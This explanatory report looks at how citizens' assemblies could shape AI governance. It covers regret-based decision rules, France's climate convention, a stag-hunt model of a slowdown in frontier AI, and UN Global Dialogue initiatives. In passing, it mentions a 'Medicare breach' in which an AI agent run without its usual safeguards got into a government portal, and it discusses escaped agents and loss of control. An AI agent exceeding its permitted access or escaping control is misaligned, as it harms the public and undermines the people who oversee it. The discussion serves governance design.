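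The regret rule also has a problem, because its result depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes dismantling existing data centres as well as halting training, with losses of 80, 90 and 5. The lowest possible loss in the third scenario falls from 50 to 5, and the largest regrets become 95 for no new rule, 55 for triggered limits, 50 for the halt and 90 for dismantling. Adding dismantling to the list changes the winner from triggered limits to the halt, even though dismantling itself does not win. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a losing candidate changes who wins. An advocate who understood the rule could propose an extreme policy in order to change the result.

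Defenders of regret can reply that the new option reveals that triggered limits leave a great deal of avoidable damage. Mogensen and Thorstad still prefer a fixed standard of acceptability that doesn't change with the list of options. They add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. If every available policy led to extinction, each would have zero regret, but nobody would call the outcome acceptable.

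A group can combine the two approaches by first excluding any policy whose loss exceeds a fixed limit in some scenario, then comparing regret among the rest. A limit of 60 excludes dismantling and the option of no new rule. Of the two policies left, triggered limits have the lower maximum regret, at 10 compared with 35 for the halt. With a limit of 55, only the halt remains. Members would then have to debate whether they could accept a loss of 60.

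## How the results reach those who govern

If an assembly chooses triggered limits, they take effect only after a minister reads its report, officials draft a law and parliament passes it. The recommendation can be cut back or dropped at any of these steps. How much of it survives depends on what kind of result the assembly produced and what the authorities promised to do with it.

### What a group can hand over

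An assembly on the council's AI advice line could produce five kinds of result. The examples are invented.

| Result | Example | What the council must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked concern | Wrong advice worries us most, then leaked records | What to do about either |
| Value statement | Getting help to people in need matters more than saving money | How much to spend, and on what |
| Red line | The agent must never pass on what callers say about their health | How to enforce the ban |
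| Policy proposal | A human adviser checks every refusal within two days | Who does the work and who pays |
| Verdict on past conduct | The council told residents about the March leak too late | Whether anyone should lose a contract or a job |

Officials can easily accept a ranked concern and then ignore it, because almost any action will seem to address it. Outsiders can more easily check whether officials have respected a red line or carried out a precise proposal. For example, anyone can find out whether Switzerland has set up the federal AI office that its assembly asked for. A verdict on past conduct is especially useful where experts disagree about the odds, because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

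Most assemblies only give advice, which the authorities may leave unanswered. A stronger arrangement requires the authorities to reply. In Belgium's German-speaking Community, which has about 80,000 residents, the regional parliament must discuss an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. A permanent citizens' council also chooses the assemblies' subjects, so residents can make politicians discuss a subject that the politicians would rather avoid.

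Binding votes on a citizens' assembly's recommendations are rare, and the assembly itself seldom casts them. When an Irish assembly recommended in 2017 that the country lift its constitutional ban on abortion, the government held a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed. For AI, Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democratic institutions, has published a proposal by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a worldwide citizens' assembly, or to add such an assembly to the board. But formal power over a company may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after staff and investors objected.

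### What France kept and dropped

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known test of a promise to act on an assembly's work. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot spent seven weekends working out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. He accepted 146 of the 149 proposals, but many of those changed on the way to becoming law.

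| What members proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes under four hours | The limit became two and a half hours |
| Tax new cars that weigh more than 1,400 kg | The threshold became 1,800 kg |
| Make energy renovation of homes compulsory by 2040 | Landlords may no longer let the worst-insulated homes, in stages from 2025 |
| Make ecocide a serious crime | It became a lesser offence |
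| Put climate protection in the first article of the constitution | Macron agreed, but the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording |
| Lower the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h | Macron rejected it |
| Put a 4% levy on large dividend payments | Macron rejected it |

Reporterre, a French environmental news site, calculated in March 2021 that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals unchanged (about 15), altered or weakened 37% (about 55) and rejected 53% (about 79). The government's own count was much more favourable because it included partly adopted proposals. When the members met again to judge the response, they rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

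The government's defenders can rightly say that 150 people had no mandate to bind a country of 67 million, and that a parliament should not simply copy out a report. For the same reasons, Macron should not have promised to apply no filter. He could honestly have promised to answer every proposal by a certain date and explain each change.

The table also shows that a proposal can be adopted in name but lose most of its effect. A threshold of two and a half hours by train covers far fewer routes than one of four hours. Similarly, an assembly on AI that wants companies to report escaped agents within 72 hours could get a law that requires reports "without undue delay". Members can make such weakening harder by stating which number matters most and what weaker version they would still accept.

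### Which tasks suit an assembly

The French members started from a target that the government had given them. There is no such target for AI, so an assembly would have to begin by asking how much risk is acceptable. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post published in August, regards this as the kind of work that assemblies do best. The post separates four tasks:

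- **Setting values.** Members decide what society wants from AI and how much risk it should bear for that. They can take their time, because nobody is waiting for them to deal with an incident.
- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** This needs specialists who can work fast, and sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous. Xiyue would keep assemblies out of it.
- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials have to act quickly, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may and may not do.
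- **Reviewing what institutions did.** Members judge afterwards whether officials and companies kept to the standards that society had set.

At present, company executives make some of the judgements about how much harm from AI is acceptable. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that society should tolerate "some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI offers. Altman knows far more than most people about what AI can do, but that expertise does not settle how much harm other people should put up with.

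The Medicare breach shows how the division could work. Before the breach, an assembly could have said under what conditions a company may run an agent without its usual safeguards. It could also have limited the government's emergency powers, for example by requiring that an order to disconnect a data centre spare hospitals and lapse after three days unless parliament renews it. After the breach, engineers would have worked out how the agent got into the portal. Later, a jury could have judged whether it was acceptable for OpenAI to wait four weeks before telling the government.

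The listed tasks are harder to separate than they appear. Emergency limits apply only after somebody declares an emergency, and whether an incident counts as "loss of control" depends partly on a definition and partly on technical facts. If officials alone decide what counts, they can escape the limits by calling the event something else, or use emergency powers when there is no emergency. The assembly would therefore need to write the definition too, with technical help. Advance limits also cover only the crises that members thought of, so scenarios and consequence maps would be useful for setting them.

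A jury that reviews a company without the power to demand documents has to rely on the company's own account. A parliamentary committee or a court can often compel witnesses to appear, so a jury would do better attached to one of those than on its own.

### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made the most ambitious proposal. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments and representative of humanity's diversity, to help decide how fast the most powerful AI develops. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

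The new proposal responds to growing support for a slowdown among the heads of AI companies. Amodei called for one on 12 September, Altman agreed within hours, and both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But Landemore and Tang think agreement among chief executives will not stop the race, because American companies compete with one another and the United States competes with China. The two contests are linked, since the main argument against binding American rules is that China would win if America slowed down.

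Landemore and Tang compare such a contest to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after the hare only for fear that someone else will. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Many people instead describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do.

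Some invented payoffs show why trust matters so much in this game. Each number is what one company or country gains.

| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows down** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 6 | 4 |

If *p* is the chance that all the rivals slow down, slowing down brings 10*p* on average and racing brings 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above 0.5. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of keeping its promise to slow down, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A cautious player therefore races, even though everyone would be better off if all of them slowed down. At 90% each, the chance is 59% and the same player slows down. A modest increase in trust can therefore change the outcome without coercion.

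Landemore and Tang say that this assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The evaluators could verify it, but the companies would hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. A rival company has little reason to trust the resulting report, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that belongs to neither side is meant to provide that credibility.

The argument depends on the contest being a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be the better choice whatever the rivals did, and the contest would be a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not help then, because even a player who was certain that the others would slow down would do better by racing. Only a penalty or a smaller prize would change the choice. President Trump seems to see the contest this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI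 is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead which might ruin everyone, including the leader, is not worth 12. But that answer depends on how likely ruin is, and the experts disagree about that. An assembly might persuade a government that its rivals will keep their word, but it would also have to persuade the government that winning the race is dangerous.

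Residents chosen by lot to act as witnesses cannot inspect a data centre themselves, so they would depend on what evaluators showed them. They could still help by making the evaluators accountable to someone other than the companies, for instance by choosing the evaluators or setting the thresholds.

### Who would convene it, and with what force

In August 2026 Landemore had published a separate plan for a global "constitution" for AI, which deals with both questions. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

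1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the text.

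Landemore thinks the United Nations (UN) is the natural body to convene that final assembly. The text would be non-binding, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades although no court can enforce it. Countries that refused to take part would lose some standing, and might lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips.

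The UN is an organisation of governments, so an assembly it convened would not be independent of them in the way Landemore and Tang want. A possible compromise is for the UN to officially recognise the assembly while a separate body chooses its members and witnesses.

Public deliberation can be too slow for AI. In France, 22 months passed between the convention's first weekend and the main law that followed it, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Landemore proposes starting with the fast, rough stage and replacing its results if there is time. An assembly could also write rules in advance, with signposts for when officials should apply them, because an assembly that first meets after an accident will be too late to affect the response.

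Secrecy is a harder problem. The findings that matter most to a decision about pace may include ways of attacking computer systems, or commercial plans that companies will not share with rivals. Courts sometimes hear such evidence in closed session, and a few members could review it in the same way and report to the rest. But the other members would then have to take the conclusion on trust, as would the Chinese or American government.

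The August plan also gives AI companies a great deal of influence at the start. Landemore accepts that a text produced this way would have "limited legitimacy" and that AI models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This comparison overlooks the fact that the companies would be summarising public demands for rules they themselves must obey. Publishing the original answers without names would let universities repeat the summary with other methods. Public funding would also help, since people may distrust even a well-run assembly if an AI company pays for it.

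The greatest obstacle is that neither the American nor the Chinese government has to act on the results. Hendrix reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, yet the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. If a majority of its own voters did not change its mind, a few hundred people from around the world probably won't. Threatening to withdraw favourable chip deals would also put little pressure on the United States, because its companies design most of the best AI chips.

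Supporters can reply that polls show a government only the public's general mood. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, calls them "broad indicators". An assembly can supply a detailed proposal, which a politician who already wants to act can adopt. It may also reach people who don't take part. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, imagine an institution that educates and activates millions of people, and governments would find it harder to ignore millions of informed voters.

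*AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, objects more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should look instead at the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Unlike an assembly, which disbands after its last weekend, a party or trade union still exists at the next election and can punish a politician who broke a promise. An assembly therefore has good reason to involve such organisations early, so that somebody will press for its proposals afterwards. This does not show that those organisations could do the assembly's work, since they usually begin with a position to defend.

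### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

Some campaigners have chosen a more modest aim, which is to connect public deliberation to meetings that governments already hold. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) introduced a design study with five models:

- **Deliberative review.** Panels of residents discuss a scientific report or the agenda of a summit, and send delegates with their conclusions.
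- **Global assembly.** Members drawn by lot from around the world write a report, while communities organise assemblies of their own.
- **Distributed dialogue.** Many local groups discuss the same questions, and organisers combine the results.
- **Collective intelligence.** Very large numbers of people contribute online, and software helps to sort what they say.
- **AI within other deliberations.** Assemblies on subjects such as health or work add questions about AI.

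Britain has tried something like the first model. In 2023 a People's Panel on AI followed the AI Safety Summit for four days, watching its webcasts and questioning some of the experts who had attended. A review of this kind costs little and has a clear deadline, but the summit's organisers have usually settled the agenda before residents see it. A global assembly can choose its own agenda, but nobody is waiting for its report.

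The Citizens' Track on AI Governance, a coalition, tries to combine the two advantages. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for a public say over data. Connected by Data held an early workshop in March with the Iswe Foundation and the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry, and describes it in *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). The coalition wants "docking points", Davies's term in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* for places in an official process where leaders have to hear and consider what assemblies have concluded.

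The results are aimed mainly at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Dialogue cannot make law, and the session ended with an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. According to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the next co-chairs should work towards "common understandings" before the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The centre notes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes specific agreements difficult.

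*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) lists what the coalition asked for before the first session. The coalition wanted the Dialogue to display the results of existing public deliberations and let residents in local assemblies question experts by video link. It also wanted the Dialogue to name questions that need wider discussion, invite assemblies around the world to take them up, and hear their answers in 2027. The coalition asked that communities affected by a policy help check whether governments keep their commitments, and that someone record how public input changed the discussions and report this to the people who gave the input.

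In July the coalition launched at the Geneva Graduate Institute and held a workshop in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions the coalition's sessions as part of a wider day of events for non-governmental groups. The sessions ran alongside the official programme, so they did not give the coalition a docking point, which would be a place within that programme. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the themes of the co-chairs' summary, but in UN language this usually means involving organisations with an interest in a subject, and residents chosen by lot do not belong to such an organisation.

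The coalition sent the UN further recommendations at the end of July, and the Citizens' Track on AI then began workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies. There is a precedent for linking an assembly to a UN meeting. Davies describes how 100 people chosen by lot met for more than 40 hours in a global assembly before COP30, the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, and how the assembly's organisers worked with the Brazilian hosts. Another group, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, plans deliberative polls on AI in more than 100 countries.

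The Center on International Cooperation (2026) reports in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that new co-chairs were preparing the Dialogue's second session by November. The centre wants them to use the UN's scientific panel on AI to guide their consultations. If they also adopt a docking point, its value will depend on details such as which official has to answer an assembly and by when. Even a good answer would not bind any country, because each would still have to turn a common understanding into its own law.

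### Rules that public input has changed

Deliberation about AI has changed a law, a standard or a company's rules in few documented cases, the clearest of which is in Taiwan. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people for an online deliberation on AI and false information. Scam advertisements with faked images of famous people were a major public complaint at the time. In July Taiwan passed a law on fraud that requires large online platforms to verify their advertisers' identities and advertisements to disclose faked likenesses. The order of events suggests that the deliberation helped, but officials were already working on laws against fraud, and it is hard to separate the deliberation's effect from that of public anger.

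Davies describes a discussion about generative AI that Britain's Department for Education commissioned in 2025. Teachers received a toolkit and ran sessions in their own classrooms, gathering the views of more than 1,000 students in six weeks. The students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers, and Davies says this changed the government's standards for generative AI in schools. The claim is plausible because the department had asked for the advice and was responsible for the standards. However, it comes from the organisation that worked on the project, and to confirm it the department would have to say which sentences it changed and why.

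Companies have changed their rules after asking the public, though mostly through surveys or online votes with little deliberation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, and trained an experimental model on the result. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than the version trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a new constitution, which a small internal team wrote with advice from some outside experts and from Claude. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025 about how its models should behave, and changed some passages of its published rules that respondents disagreed with. In both cases the company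 chose which suggestions to accept and could later reverse its decision.

Other cases stop before a government decision. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, which become rules only if the county adopts them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes how Canada's assemblies on online expression asked for a digital regulator and an ombudsperson. A government bill in 2024 would have created similar offices, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

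There is even less evidence for foresight exercises. The published case from the British government's AI scenarios, for example, names no policy that changed. Foresight may still have had unrecorded effects, since officials rarely report dropping a bad idea after a workshop.

A government that wanted better evidence could lodge its draft policy with an independent body before an assembly meets. Afterwards anyone could compare the draft with the final version, and the government would explain each change and each proposal it refused. The comparison would not show which changes officials made for other reasons, but it would stop a government from presenting a policy it had already written as the public's idea.
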